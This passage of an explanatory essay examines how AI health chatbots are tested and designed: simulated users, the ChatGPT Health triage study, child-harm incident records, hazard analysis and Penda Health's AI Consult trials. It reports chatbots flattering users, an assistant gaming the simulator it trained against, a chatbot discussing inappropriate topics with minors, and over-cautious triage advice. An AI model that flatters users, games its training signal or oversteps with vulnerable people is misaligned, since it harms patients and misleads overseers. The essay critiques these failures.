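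Nearly all users avoided the mistake, and the rest would have avoided it had they been better informed. But ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so an error by one in 100,000 would have exposed 7,000 people. Some users probably published their chats deliberately, so the true error rate is unknown. Removing the checkbox protected everybody and took away a feature that few people wanted.

### Better advice and greater exposure

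A chatbot with access to the vomiting patient's medical records would not have needed to ask about diabetes. ChatGPT users can already connect such records and, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026), apps that track exercise and diet. A chatbot with a memory of the other patient's years of slow-building migraines could notice that this headache was different. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 patients followed for four weeks used language models at every stage of their care, from deciding on treatment to understanding medical jargon. The paper argues for systems that maintain a relationship with the patient throughout.

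The same records and memories would make a leak or an accidental post much more harmful. Some exposure is also deliberate. Meta's terms, which *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) quotes, allow staff as well as software to review chats. They also let the company give information to the police when it believes there is a genuine risk of death or imminent bodily harm. Meta's software checks teenagers' chats for signs of self-harm, and a person reads the flagged chats before the company alerts a parent. Such measures may save lives, but they mean that other people sometimes read what a user tells the system.

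The possibility that staff will read chats weakens the case for confiding in an AI system. Gratch and colleagues found that people became more guarded when they believed a human was listening, whether or not one was. A company that tells users its staff may read their chats will probably hear less about suicide and drug use. If it doesn't tell them, they will keep talking, but in the false belief that their chats are private, as Meta's users did. Levy and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 12.3% of patients had withheld information from a clinician because they worried about the security or privacy of their records. Protecting what people have already disclosed therefore also encourages them to disclose more.

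Asking more questions has a downside even when nothing leaks. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one vomiting user in 100 takes insulin, and that finding this out spares each of them harm worth 1,000 points. Asking then gains an average of 10 points per user. If 2% of users give up when they see another question, and each of them loses advice worth 50 points, asking loses an average of 1 point per user, so it is clearly worthwhile. A question that matters just as much, but to only one user in 10,000, gains 0.1 points and loses the same 1 point, so it isn't worth asking. The chatbot therefore has to choose its questions well, which the models in the vomiting case failed to do.

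The balance also differs from fact to fact. Telling the system how quickly her headache came on could save the woman's life, and that detail would embarrass nobody if it leaked. Her name adds nothing to the medical advice but makes every other fact riskier to reveal. A diagnosis of diabetes or a prescription for contraceptives can change the advice but is also private.

One way to ease the conflict is to let people remove details after the conversation. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with an interview chatbot, and some of them could then revise the transcript, alone or with help from an AI. AI help reduced the identifying details people disclosed and preserved the quality of the data. A symptom chatbot could let patients do the same after it gives advice, so that it could use a fact for that advice without storing it for years. But a patient who deleted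 her diabetes from the record would have to remember to mention it the next time she was sick.

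## Whether failures can be foreseen before release

Designers can decide whether the chatbot is safe to release if they know roughly how many patients forget to mention their diabetes, and how often the chatbot then gives those patients bad advice. They don't need to predict which patients will forget, which is much harder than predicting an average across many patients. Such predictions would, however, let the chatbot ask only those patients about diabetes.

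### Individuals and averages

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, to test how well anyone can predict individual lives. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families for 15 years. As *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes, 160 research teams received information about each child from birth to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age 15.

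Even the best entries were not very accurate, and rare events were especially hard to predict. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of families in the data the teams learned from had faced eviction. A team that predicted no evictions would have been right about 94% of these families without identifying one that was at risk. Brain bleeds are much rarer than evictions, so predicting which chatbot user has one is even harder for the same reason.

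Larger-scale work has produced similar results. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) used machine learning to predict hundreds of life outcomes from detailed records of the same people over many years. The predictions were often poor, and little better than those of a simple procedure.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study behind the contest to find out why life outcomes are hard to predict. They combined the interviews with a standard method that divides prediction error into two parts. One part arises because a model has not fully learned the patterns in its data, and better algorithms or more data can reduce it. The other comes from what the data leave out. For example, a survey of nine-year-olds cannot record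 an accident that happens when they are twelve. They conclude that people should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

A chatbot's designers want to predict what someone will do in the next few minutes, which should be easier than predicting the next six years. Recent models of human choice suggest that it is, at least in set tasks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduces Centaur, a language model further trained on the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Older theories usually cover one kind of behaviour. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose but not how they learn, plan or explore. Centaur attempts to model all of these, and it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the specialised models did.

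There are good objections to relying on Centaur to foresee failures before release. It may predict choices without working anything like a human mind, in which case it could fail in a new situation, such as people using a new chatbot. The experiments it was trained on also gave people a task and a limited set of responses, whereas someone asking a chatbot about a headache can write anything or close the window. A model can also be right about a group while often being wrong about its members. If 70% of people choose the first of two options, a model that always predicts the first is wrong about three people in ten.

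An operator may be able to plan for errors using only the average rate, without knowing which users will make them. Suppose 2% of users misread a warning. Among 10,000 users, the expected number is 200, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so the actual number will nearly always be between 158 and 242. But this calculation assumes that users err independently and that somebody already knows the 2% rate, which is difficult to find before release.

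### Simulated customers

Many developers estimate such rates with simulated users, because a language model can play thousands of customers quickly and cheaply. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people. The study used 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, from an existing test of customer service agents. The test normally uses a language model as the customer. In the study, 451 people played the customers, and the tasks were then repeated with 31 simulators and the same agent (GPT-5.2).

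The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. An operator who relied on that higher figure would expect 222 failures in every 1,000 conversations with people, when the actual rate would be 364.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. This is how GPT-4o compared with people in the part:

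| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give a full name, email address and order number at the start, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators often politely tried another approach. An agent that cannot cope with missing details or an angry customer could therefore do well in the test.

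The success rates are open to doubt, because the test checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state, and the participants often disagreed with the result. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passing ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The gap between people and simulators is still informative, because the same check applied to both. The participants were playing a part too, so customers with their own money at stake might be even harder to serve.

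### What simulators get wrong

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of role play. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from a public collection, and used a language model to summarise what each user had wanted. They then had each of 24 user simulators pursue the same goals with a chatbot.

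Another model described how each real or simulated user had behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour and measured the difference between how real and simulated users were distributed across the groups, with zero meaning no difference. Two sets of real users with similar goals scored 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing, while the best simulators scored 0.246 for coding and 0.411 for writing.

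The researchers found that simulators left out things real users do and did things real users rarely do. Larger models were not reliably better simulators. Most of the simulators also behaved much like one another, so testing an agent with five of them may amount to running nearly the same test five times. Combining two simulators with different strengths came closer to real users than using either alone.

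A simulator that works for one purpose may fail for another. HumanLM, a model trained to imitate people, resembled real users almost as closely as the best simulator did on coding. In the customer service study, it scored 46.9 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. A simulator's faults are also hard to fix with better instructions. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

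Developers also use simulators to train assistants, so a simulator's mistakes can carry over into the finished product. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small model against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing simulator to the untrained original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. That assistant had earned higher scores during training, but apparently by adapting to the simulator. People preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had itself been trained on real users' messages to the original 58% of the time.

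That gain is modest and measures what people liked rather than what was good for them. But the experiment changed only the simulator, so it is strong evidence that realism matters. Making the role-playing simulator larger did not help. On a separate automated test, the choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no clear difference for mathematics or coding, where success depends more on finding a correct answer than on understanding the user.

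Simulators remain useful for quick, repeatable comparisons between many versions of an agent. They are better at revealing failures than at ruling them out. An agent that cannot help a patient, polite simulated customer who volunteers every detail will probably not do better with a real one. Success with the simulated customer is much weaker evidence that the agent will help real customers, as the simulated patients in the Oxford trial also showed. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

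### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Researchers can also test a chatbot without users by giving it a written case. They can do this within days of a release, but the result can depend heavily on how the chatbot has to answer.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports how it responded to 60 cases entered through the ordinary website between 9 and 11 January. The cases came from 30 scenarios, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with test results and examination findings added. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether somebody played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 replies.

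Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The prompt required it to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

The headline result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 replies), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. All 64 replies concerned just two conditions. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones.

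| Emergency | Under-triaged with test results | Under-triaged without them |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

With all six conditions included, the rate falls to 33 in 192, or 17%. A single rate like this doesn't estimate how often the product misses emergencies, because it depends on which conditions the researchers chose. The same reviewer pointed out that the outcome rarely changed across the 16 versions of a case, so the 960 replies provide much less evidence than replies to 960 different cases would.

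The study also tested a safeguard that should direct people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. For one patient who had a method in mind, the crisis-line message appeared in all 16 runs that gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added laboratory results. In another scenario, it appeared in 16 runs with the results and 7 without them. In four of the seven scenarios, it never appeared. Few designers would have predicted this pattern, and a tester who tried only one version of the first case would have concluded either that the safeguard always worked or that it never did.

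OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Ramaswamy and colleagues had told their reviewers that the error rates were probably a lower bound, since real patients give less complete information than a written case does.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered by giving the same 60 cases, without the variations in race, gender and so on, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They presented each case in its original wording and as a patient might put it, with the same facts. For each wording, the models had to choose a letter in one format and could answer freely in the other. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then served as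 judges, converting the free answers into letters. The emergency column covers the asthma and ketoacidosis cases behind the 52% figure.

| Wording | Answer | Correct on all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but the emergency rate tripled between the first row and the third. Every free answer counted as a miss in the third row had been scored as C. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical reply told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The AI judges often scored this as C because they had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions.

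Free answers can also look better than letter answers, as the researchers found in an earlier experiment with an asthma case they had devised. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer freely. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but the October 2026 version withdraws this as a general claim.

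Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, so their results do not show that its advice is safe. Each format also produced a new reply, so they cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. ChatGPT Health told the asthma patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 runs. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this dangerous because the patient's raised carbon dioxide signalled approaching respiratory failure. The clinician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma cases clearly required the emergency department, so some of the measured error may be disagreement between doctors.

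### Tests that allow no follow-up

About 60% of the free answers made urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. Whether such advice is safe depends on what the patient does next. A patient who checks a glucose meter and goes to hospital will be fine, but one who has no meter, feels tired and goes to sleep may not be. A test that stops after one reply records the same letter for both patients.

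This also weakens the argument that the original error rates were a lower bound. Real patients leave things out, but a chatbot can ask them for what is missing, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge the same fault in their own test. They want researchers to write the patient's answers in advance, so that the model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. The vomiting case, in which a script eventually revealed the skipped insulin, was a small test of this kind.

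Longer conversations can make advice better or worse. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether health chatbots tell different users what they want to hear. The chatbots answered factual questions consistently, which hid flattery that emerged only over several turns. The researchers also could not always reset a chatbot to a clean starting point, or find out which facts about a user affected its replies. They concluded that nobody yet has a reliable way to test these products independently in ordinary use.

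### What 1,331 incidents involving children reveal

Records of past harm cover real users and long conversations, but only after something has gone wrong. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reports in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly might have. They drew the reports from three public databases, which rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory sources. They included an incident only if AI was materially involved and the report was detailed enough to classify.

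They gave each incident one main failure, the one most directly involved in the harm.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, oversight or product design | 779 | 58.5% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 14.7% |
| Privacy and handling of data | 59 | 4.4% |

The largest category, with 398 incidents, was using AI in a way that broke expectations for the setting, such as expectations about what suits a child's age. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but is not enough on its own to anticipate the most commonly reported kinds of harm.

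The counts seem to support the interaction view, but they are weak evidence about causes because each incident gets a single label, even when several changes could each have prevented it, as in the Tempe crash. Snap's chatbot, released in an app with many young users, discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers classed this as a failure of deployment, although a model that declined those topics would also have prevented it. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers classed this as a failure of the model, although a person who checked the image first might have prevented it.

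The labels are also uncertain. Two researchers classified most of the incidents independently, then settled their differences. On a sample of 150, their agreement about the main failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat these findings as provisional. They did not record how the systems had scored on safety tests, so the data cannot show how many had passed.

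The analysis also cannot show how common any harm is, because nobody knows how many children used these systems safely. Sexualised images of children account for 316 incidents, partly because such cases reach the police and the newspapers. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never appear in a report.

The collection is much better at revealing kinds of harm that a test would miss. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so a trial with its users would not have included them. In another case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues note that a relationship like this can end in harm even if no single message breaks a rule, so a test that scores messages one at a time could miss the danger.

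### What each kind of evidence reveals, and when

Trials with people can take place before release, when it is cheapest to change a design. They are good at finding common failures, such as users leaving out symptoms or choosing badly among a chatbot's suggestions. They are poor at finding rare ones. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is:

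1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,300 conversations has a 12% chance of including an example. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 conversations. In a system that handles a million conversations a day, the failure would happen about 100 times daily.

Few researchers can afford a trial with 30,000 people, but an operator can reach that number by releasing a product in stages. In a staged release, a limited group uses the real product before everyone else. These users have real symptoms and real reasons to hurry or withhold information. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI responded to Ramaswamy and colleagues that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health while it worked on safety and reliability before a broader rollout. The early stage also allowed outsiders to test the product. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies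 Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the results appeared on 23 February, less than seven weeks after the launch.

However, a failure during a staged release can still go unnoticed. The conversation with the woman who went to bed with a brain bleed would have been polite and accurate, and the operator would learn of the harm only by finding out what happened to her afterwards. An operator can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it tested the flattering GPT-4o update. Early users may be more enthusiastic or better informed than later ones, and a few weeks is too short to reveal a dependency that takes months to develop.

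Incident records come last, usually after somebody has been harmed. Of the three, they are the most likely to reveal misuse, harm to bystanders and damage that builds up slowly, although they capture the last of these poorly. Other developers can turn an incident report into a test. After Almendralejo, anyone building an image generator could check before release whether it would make sexual images from a classmate's photograph.

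It is harder to learn whether the original product is still dangerous. Gorijavolu and colleagues point out that companies often change their chatbots without giving each version a traceable label. By the time a report appears, the company may have replaced the model, and outsiders cannot tell whether the new one has the same fault.

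## What designing for both together requires

Designers can look for dangerous combinations of human and machine behaviour while the product is still a plan, before there are any trials or incident reports. They can do this with Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers the users as well as the software.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the work into four steps: decide which losses to prevent, map who controls whom, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why each might happen. One of their examples is a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best remedy was to add the missing movement to the software,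 rather than retrain the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

### A hazard analysis of the symptom chatbot

A loss is anything the people involved would find unacceptable. The symptom chatbot could contribute to at least three losses. Someone may die or be injured because care comes too late. Other patients may be harmed because people who didn't need hospital care are ahead of them in the queue. Private health information may reach someone who shouldn't have it.

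The analyst then looks for hazards, which are conditions that designers have some control over and that would lead to these losses in bad enough circumstances. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for example, can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot control the wind. Similarly, designers of an AI system cannot control how far a user lives from the nearest hospital. The hazard behind the first loss is that a person with signs of an emergency ends the conversation believing it is safe to wait.

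Inverting the hazard gives a constraint that nobody with such signs should leave the conversation with that belief. Leveson and Thomas also recommend a constraint for when prevention fails. Here, if such a person does leave with that belief, somebody must notice and reach them. Designers could easily forget this second constraint because the conversation looks finished.

The next step is a map of who controls whom, and what they learn in return.

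| Who acts | On what | How | What they learn in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Operator | Rules, fines, orders to withdraw a product | Incident reports |
| Operator | Chatbot | Choice of model, instructions, release dates | Test scores, ratings, conversation logs |
| Chatbot | User | Questions and advice | What the user types |
| User | Her own care | Waiting, phoning, going to hospital | How she feels |
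| Health service | Patient | Examination and treatment | What the patient tells staff |

The hospital knows that the user had a bleed and the operator knows what the chatbot told her, but nobody has both facts. Testing the model alone would never reveal this gap.

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists the ways in which a control action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to provide it, provide it when it causes a hazard, provide it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon. The chatbot's main control action is advising people on what care to seek. This is what could go wrong with the headache:

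| Unsafe action | The chatbot's part | The user's part | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advises emergency care | Doesn't ask how quickly the pain began | Doesn't know that this matters | Find out how the pain began before suggesting care at home |
| Wrongly reassures her | Tends to agree with users | Suggests stress and plays down the pain | Check for danger signs before accepting a harmless explanation |
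| Suggests home care too early | Gives advice and asks questions in one message | Reads the advice and closes the window | Ask the most important question first, with no home-care advice beside it |
| Advises emergency care too late | Works through a long list of questions | Gets tired and leaves | Advise emergency care as soon as one answer justifies it |
| Stops too soon | Ends after a correct warning | Thinks the warning doesn't apply, because a painkiller has helped | Ask what she plans to do, and challenge an unsafe plan |

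Leveson traces many accidents to mistaken beliefs about the situation, and the last row contains two such mistakes. The chatbot works on the assumption that the user will follow a correct warning, and the user thinks that a duller headache is a safer one. Requiring her to say what she plans to do, and why, could reveal both mistakes.

Two of the requirements conflict, because the chatbot must ask questions before it suggests home care but must not let them delay emergency advice. The designer can meet both by having the chatbot start with the questions most likely to reveal an emergency and stop asking at the first alarming answer.

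The operator's actions should be examined in the same way. For example, replacing the model is unsafe if nobody checks that the new model's questions still cover how the pain began.

### Asking before advising

General chatbots often give advice before asking questions, though an instruction can reverse this order. A structured symptom checker always takes the user through a series of questions before recommending a level of care.

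*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared one of the best symptom checkers, Ada, with ChatGPT. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany were each given one of 27 real cases, written by patients who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care, then saw advice from one of the two systems and chose again.

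| Share choosing correctly | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Cases suitable for self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |

Ada improved people's decisions overall, but ChatGPT did not. Most of Ada's advantage came from people who learned that they could safely stay at home. The trial included too few emergencies to tell whether either system helped with them. Ada would therefore most clearly benefit the patients waiting in the queue, and the trial is much weaker evidence that it would save the woman with the headache.

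It is also unclear which part of Ada's design helped. Participants saw only a page of results. The researchers had answered Ada's questions for them and given ChatGPT each case in a single message. In separate interviews, people liked Ada's estimates of how many people with the same symptoms have each condition, and missed them in ChatGPT. Ada may also have been more accurate. The trial shows that a tool's design can matter a great deal to untrained users, but it doesn't show that Ada helped because it asked questions first.

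The result also does not apply to symptom checkers in general. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom checkers chose the right level of care in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases. The range for language models was much narrower, from 57.8% to 76.0%.

Newer chatbots can still be too cautious. ChatGPT Health recommended unnecessarily urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases in January 2026, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. A designer who considered only the first loss might think this excess caution is harmless.

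### Alerts in Nairobi's clinics

The largest test of joint design took place in clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. Penda's first AI assistant gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Its replacement, AI Consult, runs in the background and uses GPT-4o to check each section of the patient's record when the clinician finishes it. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may ignore, and red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, though the clinician still makes the decision.

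*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have given. Physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to.

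In February 2025, the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left them unresolved nearly as often as colleagues who could not. Penda found that AI Consult had become slow when many clinicians used it at once, and cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, Penda also had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached people individually and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings, compared with 40% among those who could not.

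| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first month's reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. From March, AI Consult prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. The same kind of model seems to have helped much more once the clinics had adapted to it, as the interaction view predicts. But the faster software and the coaching arrived within weeks of each other, so the study cannot separate their effects. Clinicians may also have needed a month to get used to the tool.

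There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped write it. The physicians judged written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Visits with the tool took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of the patients in the AI Consult group who answered a follow-up call were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

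A correct warning is of little use if nobody sees it. During the first month, an infant who later died arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult issued several red warnings to check the child's breathing and give oxygen. Investigators could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because red warnings were not reliably visible at the time.

Some of the safeguards also caused problems. In testing, acknowledging one red warning made the software check the next, unfinished section, which could set off another warning and then another. Penda's engineers fixed this before release. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Warnings about incomplete histories were reasonable, but there were so many that Penda relaxed the standard to stop clinicians from ignoring them all.

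### The randomised trial

A more rigorous trial of AI Consult began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. They followed patients for 14 days and had experts decide which patients' treatment had failed.

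Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. For every 1,000 patients, AI Consult may prevent as many as 13 failures or cause one extra failure. Notes, recorded diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool, as in the first study.

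The trial probably underestimates what AI Consult could do, because nobody added incentives to use it. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used the tool in the earlier study and remembered what they learned from it.

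However, most patients at a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician writes, so even full compliance might not have changed outcomes much. The two studies together give good evidence that joint design can change clinicians' records and fairly good evidence that it changes their decisions, but they do not establish that it makes patients healthier. A trial that randomised the coaching as well as the software would better test the interaction view.

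### Committing to a judgement first

AI Consult waits until the clinician has written something down, so clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. This should make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend a stronger version for important decisions, in which people have to justify their choice in their own words. Their perspective paper does not test the idea.

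Clinicians can also become too committed to a plan before a check runs. Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda moved the check to the moment when the clinician finished typing, which left time to change the plan in private.

The participants in Kopka's trial also chose a level of care before they saw any advice. Afterwards, 73% of those who saw Ada's advice and 83% of those who saw ChatGPT's kept their original choice. Nobody saw the advice first, so the trial cannot show whether choosing first made people think harder or made them stubborn.

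A clinician's first judgement is worth protecting from a machine's mistakes because it draws on training. There is much less reason to protect the first judgement of the woman with the headache. If the chatbot asks her to commit to an explanation before it advises her, she may decide the cause is stress and then defend that view. It would be safer to ask her for facts first, and for her plan only after she has read the advice.

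### Limiting actions that cannot be undone

Kasneci and Kasneci propose letting an AI system take low-risk actions by itself, requiring a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. The symptom chatbot could then save a note without confirmation but would need the user's agreement to cancel an appointment.

Asking people to confirm an action is a weak safeguard where they approve nearly everything. Making the action reversible would often work better. If the clinic holds a cancelled appointment for an hour, the user can undo a mistake that she and the chatbot both missed at first, though another patient has to wait an hour for the slot.

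A limit can also block an action that somebody urgently needs. Reverse thrust helps an aircraft slow down after landing but is dangerous in the air, so software prevents pilots from using it until sensors detect that the wheels are carrying weight. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012 and touched down so softly that the sensors did not respond. The pilots assumed that reverse thrust had engaged as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it hit a road embankment.

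A designer could make the same mistake with a chatbot that can call an ambulance. Requiring the user to confirm the call would prevent false alarms, but someone losing consciousness cannot confirm it. The analyst therefore has to check each new safeguard against the list of unsafe actions and ask what happens if it operates at the wrong time.

### Handing over to a person

When a chatbot reaches its limits, it can pass the patient to a human with a summary of what it has learned. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, with 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China, where many people see a specialist without a referral. Patients in two of the three groups spoke for about three and a half minutes to a chatbot called PreA, which took their history and wrote a report for the specialist.

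Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average for patients who had used PreA by themselves and 4.41 minutes for those who had not, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. They rated its help with coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for the comparison group's reports, though those gave only the patient's age and sex. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, and having staff available to help with the chatbot made no clear difference.

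Doctors copying a summary's mistakes is a clear danger. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had read PreA's reports from the notes of those who had not. It did little better than chance, which is reassuring, although the test could miss a rare copied error. The trial measured time and opinions, not whether patients recovered. Its patients were also already at the hospital, and a good summary would help the woman with the headache only after she had decided to go.

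### Watching for drift after release

Both the software and its users change after release. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. A long run of good answers builds trust, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. They recommend monitoring whole conversations and longer periods of use.

The share of red warnings left unresolved at Penda is a good example of a measure that tracks people and software together. It rises if clinicians stop reading the warnings, if the warnings become less useful or if the software becomes too slow. Penda could find out which of these is happening by looking at individual cases and talking to staff.

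However, when managers reward people for a measure, it can lose its value because people learn to improve the number rather than what it measures. Clinicians might have learned to write notes that AI Consult would approve. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may explain why ratings by two AI models showed treatment errors falling by 19% and 22%, while physicians' ratings of the same kind of records showed a fall of 13%.

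The operator of a home chatbot has a harder task, because it rarely learns what happened to its users. It could message a user an hour after a conversation about a sudden headache to ask how they are. That would help enforce the constraint about noticing people who leave too soon, and provide some of the missing information about outcomes. But the operator would have to store contact details with health information. Only about 39% of Penda's patients answered their follow-up calls, and a user who has collapsed is especially unlikely to reply.

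### What European law asks for

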